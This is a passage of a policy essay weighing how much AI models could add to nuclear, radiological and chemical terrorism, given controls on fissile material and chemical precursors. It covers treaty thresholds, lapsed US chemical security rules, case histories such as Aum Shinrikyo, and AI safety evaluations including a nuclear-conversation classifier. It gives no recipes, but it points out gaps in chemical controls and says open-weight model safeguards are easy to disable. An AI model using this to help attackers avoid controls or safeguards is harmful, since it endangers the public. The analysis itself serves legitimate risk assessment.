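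Harvard political scientist Graham Allison argued in a 2004 book that nuclear terrorism was inevitable unless governments changed course, a claim he revisited in an article for NDU Press (2018). No such attack has happened, but this is only weak evidence against the more alarming forecasts, because Allison's prediction was conditional and no group is publicly known to have held enough material to try.

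### What a better adviser would change

A simple calculation shows why this dispute matters for AI. Suppose again that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining the material, an even chance of building a working device once it has the material, and an even chance of delivering the device. Its overall chance of success is 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000. Perfect advice on construction would make building a working device certain once the group had the material, which would double the overall chance to 1 in 2,000.

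If construction is instead much harder, and the group has only one chance in fifty of managing it, the overall chance starts at 1 in 100,000. Perfect advice could multiply that by fifty, which would bring it to 1 in 2,000. So the more skilled someone thinks terrorists already are, the less an AI model could add at this stage, in their view. In both cases, the overall chance can't exceed the group's chance of obtaining the material.

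The fifty-fold increase would also require advice to remove whatever makes construction hard. Several of the obstacles Levi lists, such as working the material safely and avoiding accidents, call for practical skill. Unlike a library, a model can coach people through a task and answer questions when something goes wrong. It is uncertain how much this makes up for missing experience, and no public experiment has measured it for nuclear work.

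Levi argued that defenders could reduce the risk substantially by making failure slightly more likely at each stage of a plot. A six-stage plot with an 80 percent chance of passing each stage succeeds 26 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of the time if the chance per stage falls to 70 percent. A general-purpose AI model could have the opposite effect. By helping a little with everything, including finance, travel and communications, it could more than double the group's chance of success without revealing anything about nuclear physics.

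An AI model might also affect whether a group decides to try. Potter notes that many terrorist organisations, including al Qaeda, seem to be cautious in choosing tactics. Their members may be willing to die, but not in a futile operation. Levi therefore saw value in anything that made them think failure was more likely. He pointed out that cocaine smugglers carry on although a shipment from South America has only a 35 to 70 percent chance of reaching the United States. Someone with a single small stock of fissile material might not accept those odds. An AI model that gave confident advice could weaken this deterrent, even if the advice was poor.

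### Help with the theft itself

The calculation above kept the chance of obtaining material at one in a thousand. In 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and the Frontier Model Forum brought nuclear security specialists and AI developers together to consider whether AI could raise that chance. They held virtual sessions in July and October, along with other consultations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes the discussions for the Vienna Center, and the Frontier Model Forum published its own account in January 2026.

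The experts most feared the theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that someone might use in a nuclear device, and the sabotage of a nuclear facility that released enough radiation to severely harm people and the environment.

Three abilities of AI models might in theory weaken the security of nuclear sites. A model could combine large amounts of scattered public information to infer where a site is vulnerable, help develop and refine an attack plan, and produce convincing false messages or data to deceive staff. Lackner and Kara report general agreement that most of the help would come before an attack, in choosing and planning it. At the highest-risk sites, attackers would probably still need to be physically present to complete the attack.

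From this the Frontier Model Forum concluded that AI looks like a possible "accelerant" of existing threats, making familiar kinds of attack easier to prepare, rather than a source of entirely new ones. That could still matter a great deal for a group without fissile material, because help with planning a theft acts on the material limit itself. In the example above, a model that doubled the chance of a successful theft would double the group's overall chance of success. It would also raise the upper limit on that chance, which even perfect construction advice could not do.

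Nuclear operators protect each target with several independent layers of defence and give the most dangerous material the most layers. A capable model could weaken the layers that depend on restricting information about layouts, transport schedules and alarm systems, but not the walls, the armed guards or the isolation of control systems from outside networks.

The ability to deceive people may matter more than the other two. Bunn found that insiders took part in all the known thefts of weapon-usable material, and the Frontier Model Forum says that AI-assisted manipulation could be particularly useful for finding and exploiting insiders. Even with that help, an attacker would be far from having an employee's access, because a recruit has to agree, stay quiet and get past the site's own checks. But a model might make insider access somewhat easier to get.

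Some participants doubted that any of this was new. Software could sift large amounts of data before the latest AI models arrived, and Lackner and Kara acknowledge uncertainty about how much the newest ones add. Both sides rely on expert opinion, and neither publication reports a test of what attackers could do with and without a model. The discussions also predate some important developments. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The Vienna meetings had considered cyberattacks in support of physical attacks, and a 2025 judgement about how difficult such cyberattacks are may already be too optimistic.

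Attackers can also use open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Lackner and Kara observe that the safeguards on these models are easy to disable, and conclude that the responsibility for protecting nuclear sites will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. The Frontier Model Forum paid for the workshops, and its members have an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the reasoning is sound, because operators can't rely on AI companies to control models that are already public. The more operators prepare for those models, the less a stolen model would help attackers, unless it was much more capable.

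The abilities that could help such a group, such as planning a burglary or breaking into a computer network, are not specifically nuclear either. The Frontier Model Forum says that they matter equally for other critical infrastructure, and that apart from the threat to the sites, it is hard to identify harmful knowledge that is specific to nuclear material. A test of a model's knowledge of nuclear physics would miss these abilities. A developer that secured its weights because the model was good at hacking would also be protecting nuclear sites, regardless of how much the model knew about uranium.

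The argument from material controls doesn't apply to sabotage, because an attacker who wants to release radiation from a nuclear power plant doesn't need to obtain any fissile material. The harm could be great, and Lackner and Kara point out that the effects of the 1986 Chernobyl accident are still significant nearly 40 years later. The barriers to such an attack are the plant's physical defences and safety systems, so any reason to dismiss AI help with sabotage has to come from the strength of those barriers.

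### What developers have tested

The Vienna meetings avoided weapon design because discussing it properly requires classified information. The main public evidence on AI and weapon design comes from Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw out dangerous answers. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could legally share.

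Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To test it, the company generated artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked the labels. Using artificial prompts meant the company did not have to show the government its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

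These figures are good, but the test was small. If the classifier's only mistakes were the 5.2 percent of concerning prompts it missed, the overall error rate of 3.8 percent means that about 73 percent of the 300 prompts were concerning and about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of getting all 80 right. Real users also talk about nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted how hard it is to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

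The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

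Like other filters, the classifier would not apply to a stolen copy. A good classifier increases what a thief could gain, because it widens the gap between the model Anthropic serves and the same model without filters. Anthropic's account also omits how much useful help the NNSA's testers got from Claude, which would be the most relevant number for deciding how well to guard the model.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theatre, according to the institute's summary of Matthew Gault's article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025). She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. In the Federation of American Scientists report, Austin Long of MIT says AI could speed up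 weapon design for countries with extensive records of nuclear tests, but he thinks that without such data it is unlikely to change which countries get the bomb.

If Khlaaf is right, the argument from material controls becomes stronger, because the weights would contain little dangerous nuclear knowledge to steal. The best reason to doubt her is the Nth Country Experiment, in which Dobson and Selden had no secrets either but reached a credible design by reasoning from public sources. A model's ability to do the same depends on how well it reasons as well as on what it has read, and models' reasoning has been improving. Long's point is stronger for advanced weapons, where test data matter most, than for the crude device a terrorist group would want.

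Outsiders can't easily settle the question by experiment. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. The Livermore physicists needed security clearances because their own ideas would be classified. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* says it is imaginable that AI models will run into the same law. A researcher who got a good design from a model might not be allowed to publish it, or even to show colleagues why it was good.

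The Frontier Model Forum says that companies face a similar problem, because without realistic information about threats they struggle to design tests or decide which results should count as dangerous. Herzog and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of more than 100 experts in California in April 2026, add that AI companies may be the first to notice a new ability but need weapons specialists to judge whether it creates a real risk. A reader without a security clearance therefore has to take any claim about a model's skill at weapon design largely on trust. There is much better public evidence that a terrorist group would struggle to get the fissile material.

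### Radiological devices

A radiological device, or dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It needs no fissile material, so the limits on uranium and plutonium don't apply to it. Hospitals and factories worldwide use radioactive sources, and these make up most of the lost and stolen items in the IAEA's incident database. Step three of the argument, that access to material is a tighter limit than knowledge, is much weaker for dirty bombs.

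A radiological device would also do far less harm than a nuclear explosion. The harm would mainly be contamination, with the cost of evacuating an area, cleaning it and doing without it in the meantime. Potter describes radiological devices as a more probable threat than a nuclear explosion but a less consequential one, and notes that Levi's book leaves them out. The Vienna meetings left them out too, although Lackner and Kara say that the concern about AI helping attackers get past security also applies to sites with highly radioactive sources.

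An AI model could add less for a group that has no fissile material, because a device that produces no chain reaction requires none of the design work that took Dobson and Selden three years. Anyone arguing for expensive weight security would have to show that a stolen model added enough risk to meet Karnofsky's $10 billion test.

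## How far do precursor controls limit chemical weapons?

Chemical weapons use a substance's toxicity to harm people. Some of these substances, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX, have almost no other use, but others, such as chlorine, are common industrial products. Nuclear controls deal mainly with two materials that a few governments hold, whereas chemical controls have to cover an industry with factories and customers in nearly every country.

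### The ban and the lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. Under the treaty, every toxic chemical and precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

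Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. It covers chemicals that appear on no list, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, so nobody can get round the ban by inventing a new agent. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if someone keeps it to gas people.

Inspectors can't see intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what plants must report. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each schedule.

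Schedule 1 covers agents that countries have made or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives, and the precursors used in the last step of making them, provided they have little or no peaceful use. No member may produce more than one tonne of these chemicals a year or hold more than one tonne at any time. The small lawful demand comes from research, medicine and testing protective equipment.

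Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but aren't made by industry in large quantities. One is a mustard gas precursor that manufacturers also use in water-based inks, according to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk. It includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons and factories use to make plastics. It also includes a precursor found in shampoos and household cleaners.

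The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lighter rules for listed chemicals that are more widely traded for lawful uses, so it is least strict about the ones that are easiest to buy. This is a sensible compromise for the chemical industry, but it means that a chemical on a control list may be sold in shops.

### What the thresholds catch

A plant has to declare its activities only above certain annual quantities, and routine inspections usually start at larger quantities. The table draws on the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, from the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, and the inspection limits listed by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the treaty.

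| Category | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, in a research or medical laboratory | 100 g | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic agents | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
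| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

These figures make sense if the aim is to stop a government from building an arsenal. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty, the United States about 28,000, and Syria about 1,300. Inspections for Schedule 2 precursors begin at ten tonnes, which is less than 1 percent of even Syria's total. A government that wanted a militarily useful stock would have to run plants well above the thresholds and leave them out of its declarations.

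A terrorist group works on a much smaller scale. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a few kilograms of impure sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In a year, a factory can handle more than 100 times that weight of a Schedule 2 precursor, or thousands of times that weight of a Schedule 3 chemical, without declaring it.

Lower thresholds would bring more lawful suppliers into the records, but terrorists still wouldn't report themselves, and the records contain little about customers. A plant that declares a Schedule 2 chemical must name the countries it exports to, but for domestic sales it has to state only whether the chemical went to another industry, a trader or some other destination. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only producers must declare their plants, as vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* sets out for the United States, so a company that only buys and uses them doesn't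 appear in the records.

Inspections have a similar focus. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors check that the plant isn't making any Schedule 1 chemical, that its output matches its declaration, and that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals. They choose sites unpredictably, examine records and take samples. They must give at least 48 hours' notice, normally stay no longer than 96 hours, and can visit the same site no more than twice a year under these rules. Britain's energy department, DESNZ, which implements the treaty there, says the purpose is to check a member's declarations at first hand. Before the Covid-19 pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and members have declared thousands of sites, so many wait years for a visit.

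The treaty's one tool for undeclared sites is the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory. No government demanded one in the treaty's first 28 years. A government would also have to suspect a particular place first, and if that place were a terrorist workshop, the host country's own police would presumably act before any inspection.

The trade rules have little effect on small groups either. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they need an end-use certificate from the receiving government to export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members. Only four countries are outside the treaty, so these limits affect very little of the world's chemical trade.

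### Export licences and national law

A second set of controls predates the treaty. Governments founded the Australia Group in 1985, after finding that Iraq had used some ingredients from ordinary Western suppliers to make the chemical weapons it used against Iran. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Its members keep a common list of production equipment and more than 80 precursors, some of which are on no CWC schedule, and they require an export licence for each item. They also tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer turned down in one country can't go to the next. The arrangement isn't legally binding, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

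Export licences make it harder for a government without a large chemical industry to build an arsenal from imports. Britain acknowledged in 2014 that its companies had sold Syria hundreds of tonnes of chemicals in the 1980s that were probably used to make nerve agents. A licensing officer today would be much more likely to stop such a sale. But a licence is required only when goods cross a border, so this control does not affect a group that buys from a supplier in its own country.

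Controls on domestic sales depend on national law, which the CWC obliges each member to adopt. By the end of July 2025, 159 members, or 82 percent, had supplied the text of their laws (OPCW, 2025). Only 114 fully required licences for plants that produce Schedule 1 chemicals, and 118 had a full system for declaring plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Many of the others have little chemical industry to regulate, so the gap may matter less than it appears to. But a country with few chemical plants and no such law might still suit a small group trying to avoid notice.

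Controls can also lapse in a country with a very large chemical industry, as they did in the United States. The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), introduced in 2007, were meant to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that held them. The programme had its own list of chemicals and quantities. By 2023 it classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Those sites had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

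The legal authority for CFATS expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), but the bill stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul blocked a quick vote, Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The programme had not returned by September 2026, when Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reviewed the consequences of the lapse in *Chemical Security* (2026).

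High-risk companies now decide for themselves how much security they need. Officials and companies both say the most significant loss is the check of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private firms can't search themselves. When the programme ended, it was vetting about 500,000 people, which cost the responsible agency roughly $500,000 a year. The agency still offers voluntary advice and training, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025, and it has cut most site assessments. The GAO recommended a voluntary vetting scheme, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected it.

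Nobody has measured how much less secure the plants have become. The agency told auditors in June 2026 that it had not assessed this, so the claim that security has declined depends on the judgement of officials and companies. The companies' view is some evidence, because they had to pay to comply with CFATS and still wanted part of it restored.

The department also estimates that high-risk chemicals, if terrorists turned them into weapons, could at worst have an effect equivalent to a nuclear explosion. No chemical attack by a terrorist group has come near that. The closest precedent for a disaster at a plant is the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, where about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped from a pesticide factory and killed several thousand people. An attacker who caused such a release would use chemicals already at the plant, so precursor controls would not prevent it, just as limits on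 uranium do not prevent the sabotage of a reactor.

### Regulated, but not scarce

A material is regulated if the law limits who may have it or what they may do with it, and scarce if so little of it exists, or so few people hold it, that someone without permission has almost nowhere to get it. Plutonium is both. Most chemicals that matter for weapons are regulated to some degree, but few are scarce.

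Several industrial chemicals are toxic without any chemical processing, so someone who uses one as a weapon doesn't need precursors. Chlorine is the clearest example. Armies used it in the First World War, but it is on none of the three schedules because waterworks and plastics factories depend on it. The world produces tens of millions of tonnes of chlorine a year, compared with a total stock of about 1,800 tonnes of fissile material.

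Many precursors also have large lawful markets. A regulator can ask sellers to know their customers and report odd orders, but an order from a plausible business looks much like thousands of others. Even Schedule 1 includes ricin, a poison from castor beans, which farmers grow for their oil.

The treaty's lists also lag behind new chemical weapons. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok group of nerve agents during the Cold War, and outsiders had heard of them by the 1990s. But no schedule included them in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. Skripal survived, but a local woman later died after contact with the discarded poison. In 2019, members agreed to add the group to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022). The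 OPCW (2020) then advised governments to declare the new entries under the existing Schedule 1 rules.

A single entry in the schedules can cover a whole family of related compounds. By the end of 2023 members had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, and NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* includes 84 that belong to the new Schedule 1 entries. But similar compounds can still fall outside the entries. In August 2020, two months after the additions took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that the OPCW found to be structurally similar to the new entries but not on the list. Using it as a weapon was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but no plant would have had to declare it as a Schedule 1 chemical, and the same would be true of a new agent designed with an AI model.

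Chemical controls have done better than nuclear ones at eliminating declared stockpiles. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. A terrorist group therefore has very little finished agent to steal and would have to make its own, whereas it would be more likely to steal fissile material than to make it.

Regulation can also catch people where it can't create a shortage. In 2018 German police arrested a man in Cologne who had produced some ricin at home. A foreign intelligence service had noticed his unusual online purchases of castor beans, which anyone could buy. Controls of this kind put attackers at risk of discovery each time they buy something, and the risk grows with the size of the order. There is no public record of how many plots have failed this way or how many people never tried, so the known attacks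 probably understate what the controls achieve.

### Aum Shinrikyo

No terrorist group has devoted more resources to chemical weapons than Aum Shinrikyo. The cult had about 10,000 followers in Japan and many more in Russia. Its wealth is often put at $1 billion, although that figure is hard to verify, and it spent an estimated $10 million to $30 million on chemical weapons. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin work, had postgraduate training in organic chemistry, and other members had studied science or engineering. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) used insiders' testimony in *Aum Shinrikyo* to examine the difficulties the cult ran into.

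Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first, but its botulinum toxin was harmless and its anthrax injured nobody, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. The cult was more successful with chemicals. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig said that a suitably trained person making chemical agents can "follow the recipe", whereas growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel.

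Getting the ingredients for sarin was not Aum Shinrikyo's main obstacle. The cult bought what it needed on the open market through companies that looked like ordinary chemical businesses. Police did not look seriously at the purchases until people had died. At the time, Japan had no law against making sarin, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Japan did belong to the Australia Group, but its export controls did not cover domestic sales.

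On 27 June 1994 members of the cult released sarin from a converted truck in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule against it in a land dispute. Seven people died soon afterwards, an eighth died in 2008, and several hundred were injured. On 20 March 1995 five members released sarin on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Most of those counted as injured had mild symptoms or went to hospital because they feared exposure.

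These attacks were far smaller than the cult had planned. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war, and the cult built a factory near Mount Fuji to produce 70 tonnes of sarin. The factory never worked properly. Pipes leaked, workers fell ill, and neighbours complained about the smell. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of a sarin by-product nearby, and the cult hurriedly destroyed its stocks and disguised the building. When it learned in March that a police raid was imminent, it rushed to make a new batch, which was only about 30 percent sarin. The attackers' only means of spreading it was puncturing plastic bags. They carried about 7 kg of the liquid onto the trains, compared with the planned 70 tonnes.

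Danzig's remark about recipes applies to the cult's laboratory, where a trained chemist made sarin, but not to its factory. Producing a dangerous chemical by the tonne requires engineers who can build equipment that doesn't leak or corrode, and an organisation that can keep it running without poisoning its own staff. The cult couldn't buy this experience along with its equipment. The Tokyo sarin was of poor quality partly because of this inexperience, but also because the threat of a police raid left the cult little time to make it.

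The Aum Shinrikyo case doesn't test today's controls, because most of them did not exist at the time. Orders large enough to make 70 tonnes of sarin would probably alarm a Japanese supplier now. But the amount the cult used in Tokyo would require much smaller purchases, which would fall below current reporting thresholds.

### Islamic State and the Syrian government

Unlike the Aum case, the wars in Syria and Iraq allow a comparison between a terrorist group with its own territory and a state with a chemical weapons programme. Both the group and the state used chlorine, and both had access to more dangerous agents.

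Islamic State held cities, oil fields and university laboratories at its height, so national chemical controls had no effect in much of the area where it operated. It used chlorine from industrial supplies and produced sulphur mustard, a blister agent that armies first used in 1917. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that it was responsible for a mustard attack on the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015. Over about three years, the group carried out dozens of chemical attacks. These injured many people, including several hundred in the Iraqi town of Taza in March 2016, but killed few, and its guns and ordinary bombs did far more damage. Its mustard was crude, and it mostly delivered the agent in improvised rockets and mortar shells that carried small amounts.

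This case is perhaps the best evidence of what precursor controls contribute, because the controls were largely absent. A wealthy group with thousands of fighters and no police to fear still failed to cause mass deaths with chemicals, and shortages of ingredients can hardly explain that failure. The comparison is imperfect, because airstrikes on the group's production sites and the death or capture of some of its specialists must have held it back.

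Unlike Islamic State, the Syrian government had a decades-old programme, specialised factories, trained staff, and aircraft and rockets to deliver the agents. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. The United States estimated 1,429 deaths, while other counts were several hundred. The Syrian government denied responsibility, but Western governments and many independent investigators attributed the attack to its forces. Even by the lower counts, the attack killed many times as many people as Aum's two sarin attacks combined.

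Syria joined the CWC within weeks, under threat of American airstrikes, and handed over its declared stock of about 1,300 tonnes for destruction. Its declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 sarin killed around 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation held the government responsible. Meanwhile, government forces had turned to chlorine, which they could obtain legally for water treatment. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to 2018 and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government, most with chlorine. In Douma in April 2018, a chlorine cylinder dropped from a helicopter killed 43 people, according to the OPCW's investigators.

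Most of the chlorine attacks killed few people or none, and their main effect was to frighten civilians out of their shelters and homes. The Syrian record suggests that removing the sarin stock reduced the worst danger, since the government's later attacks were mostly far less deadly than Ghouta. Chemical attacks continued because the government could use chlorine, a common industrial product, instead.

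### What sets the limit

After Aum's sarin attack in Tokyo, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019). No terrorist group has since caused as many casualties with a chemical weapon as Aum did. Conventional explosives have been much deadlier against similar targets. The bombs on Madrid commuter trains in March 2004 killed more than 190 people, about 15 times as many as the Tokyo attack, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

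The obstacles to a chemical attack lie mostly in the steps after the precursors are bought. A toxic cloud thins as it spreads, and much of the agent never reaches anyone, so killing many people outdoors generally takes a large quantity. Producing that much requires an industrial plant, which is dangerous to run and hard to hide. Dispersing the agent well is also difficult, and armies spent decades testing ways to do it. Aum failed at both production and dispersal, Islamic State managed modest production but had poor means of delivery, and the Syrian army solved both problems.

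Suppose, for illustration, that a group has one chance in two of buying what it needs without being caught, one in twenty of turning it into a large quantity of agent, and one in five of dispersing that effectively. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 200. If every precursor were freely available, the chance would double to 1 in 100. If precursors stayed controlled but the group solved its production problems, the chance would rise twentyfold, to 1 in 10. The difficulty of getting materials limits the group's chance of success to at most one in two, which is too high to offer much protection. In the earlier nuclear example, the limit was 1 in 1,000.

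These steps overlap somewhat. A group that can't buy a controlled precursor may try to make it from simpler chemicals, which are usually easier to get. Each extra step takes time, creates waste and fumes, and is another point where an inexperienced chemist can fail. Precursor controls therefore work partly by raising the skill an attacker needs, and they are most effective against people who lack it. Chemical knowledge can partly replace a controlled material, whereas a terrorist group without fissile material has no such alternative, so step three of the argument is much weaker for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones.

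## What could an AI model add to a chemical weapons attempt?

Chemical knowledge can partly make up for the lack of a controlled chemical, so an AI model might help an attacker both get around precursor controls and carry out the later steps. It could explain known methods to a novice, solve practical problems for someone who has already started, or propose toxic molecules that aren't on any control schedule. Precursor controls limit some of these kinds of help more than others.

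In the earlier chemical illustration, controls on precursors remove half of the extra risk from AI. A group had one chance in two of buying what it needed, one in twenty of producing a large quantity of agent and one in five of dispersing it well, or 1 in 200 overall. If an AI model doubles the chance of production to one in ten, the overall chance rises to 1 in 100, an increase of 1 in 200. If anyone could buy the precursors freely, the same help would add 1 in 100. In the nuclear illustration, where a group had one chance in 1,000 of obtaining the material, scarcity removed 99.9 percent of the extra risk.

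### Explaining known methods

Most chemical weapons agents are decades old, and chemists have written about them at length. A model that repeats this literature gives a novice little that a good library wouldn't. Unlike a library, though, it can explain the material at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published some of the best evidence on how much chemistry they know. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers models released up to that October. The institute has private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. Models overtook the experts in biology in early 2024, and the best now score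 roughly 61 percent in that subject. The institute describes chemistry as "quickly catching up".

Part of that lag may arise because the institute reports models' scores relative to experts' scores. The chemists did better on their questions than the biologists did on theirs, so a model that scored 61 percent on both sets would beat the biologists by 60 percent but the chemists by only 27 percent. The figures therefore don't show that models know less chemistry than biology.

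They also don't measure uplift. The test compares a model with an expert, whereas the risk depends on what a novice can do with the model and couldn't do with a search engine. A novice who understands a method still has to buy the ingredients. Precursor controls work best against novices, who can't easily change their plans when a supplier refuses an order or asks questions.

A model could reduce that protection by helping the novice avoid listed chemicals. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, set up a working group on AI with 15 specialists from 14 countries, which met throughout 2025 and published its conclusions in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group wrote that illicit production of chemical warfare agents had historically required extensive tacit knowledge, as well as precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. It concluded that the AI tools chemists now use to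 plan how to make a molecule can lower the technical barriers to planning and shorten the time it takes.

The tools can't deliver the chemicals, but the group warned of "blind spots" in the treaty's system, where someone might make an agent from precursors that are on no schedule. It recommended that the OPCW use planning software to look for such gaps first. The group presented this as a danger to investigate and cited no case of an attacker finding a gap with AI.

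Avoiding a listed chemical usually adds steps at which an inexperienced chemist can fail. In the illustration, even a model that guaranteed the group could buy the ingredients would only double its overall chance of success, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. If the alternative route also halved the group's chance of production, its overall chance would return to 1 in 200.

### Practical problems

Precursor controls are least effective against help given after an attacker has the chemicals. An attacker whose process has gone wrong needs a diagnosis, and export licences and inspections don't limit who can get one.

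The UK AI Security Institute tests models' troubleshooting ability with questions about common problems in experimental work. A model first outperformed experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. The best model scored almost 90 percent higher than experts, but that figure probably describes biology, because the institute gives it alongside the biologists' score of 44 percent rather than the chemists' 38 percent. In mid-2025, models also beat experts for the first time at troubleshooting from photographs, which matters for novices who can't describe what they see.

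These are still written answers, which other AI models grade. The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work, so this comparison doesn't show how much the model contributed. The institute doesn't specify in its account whether the tasks involved chemistry.

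Its clearest comparison between people with and without AI asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading AI model as for those with only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the AI group would have. That is a large effect on written plans, but a plan for a virus is weak evidence about chemistry.

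A model might help chemical work more or less than it helps biological work. Danzig's remark about recipes suggests that written advice could help more in a chemistry laboratory than in a biology one. Aum Shinrikyo's troubles with its factory suggest that such advice could help less with making larger quantities. Asking a model about a failed experiment is a poor test of whether it could have helped build and run that factory.

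### The Norwegian bomber

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenge the assumption that tacit knowledge protects the public. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, along with past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They use these examples to identify what makes a technical project succeed and how much of that a language model can put into words. They argue that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

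The case is evidently Anders Breivik's. His bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. He worked alone and was not a trained chemist, so his success counts against any claim that difficult chemistry always needs years of supervised practice. It also counts against relying on material controls, because he obtained his ingredients as well as learning to use them.

Breivik's case is less useful as a guide to chemical weapons. An explosive releases its energy where it stands, so he did not have to work out dispersal, at which Aum failed and Islamic State mostly failed. We also can't tell from one success how many others tried and gave up or injured themselves. He built his bomb in 2011, more than a decade before capable language models existed. If a determined amateur could learn enough from written sources then, a model today might add less for someone like him. It could add more for people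 with less patience, and there are many more of them.

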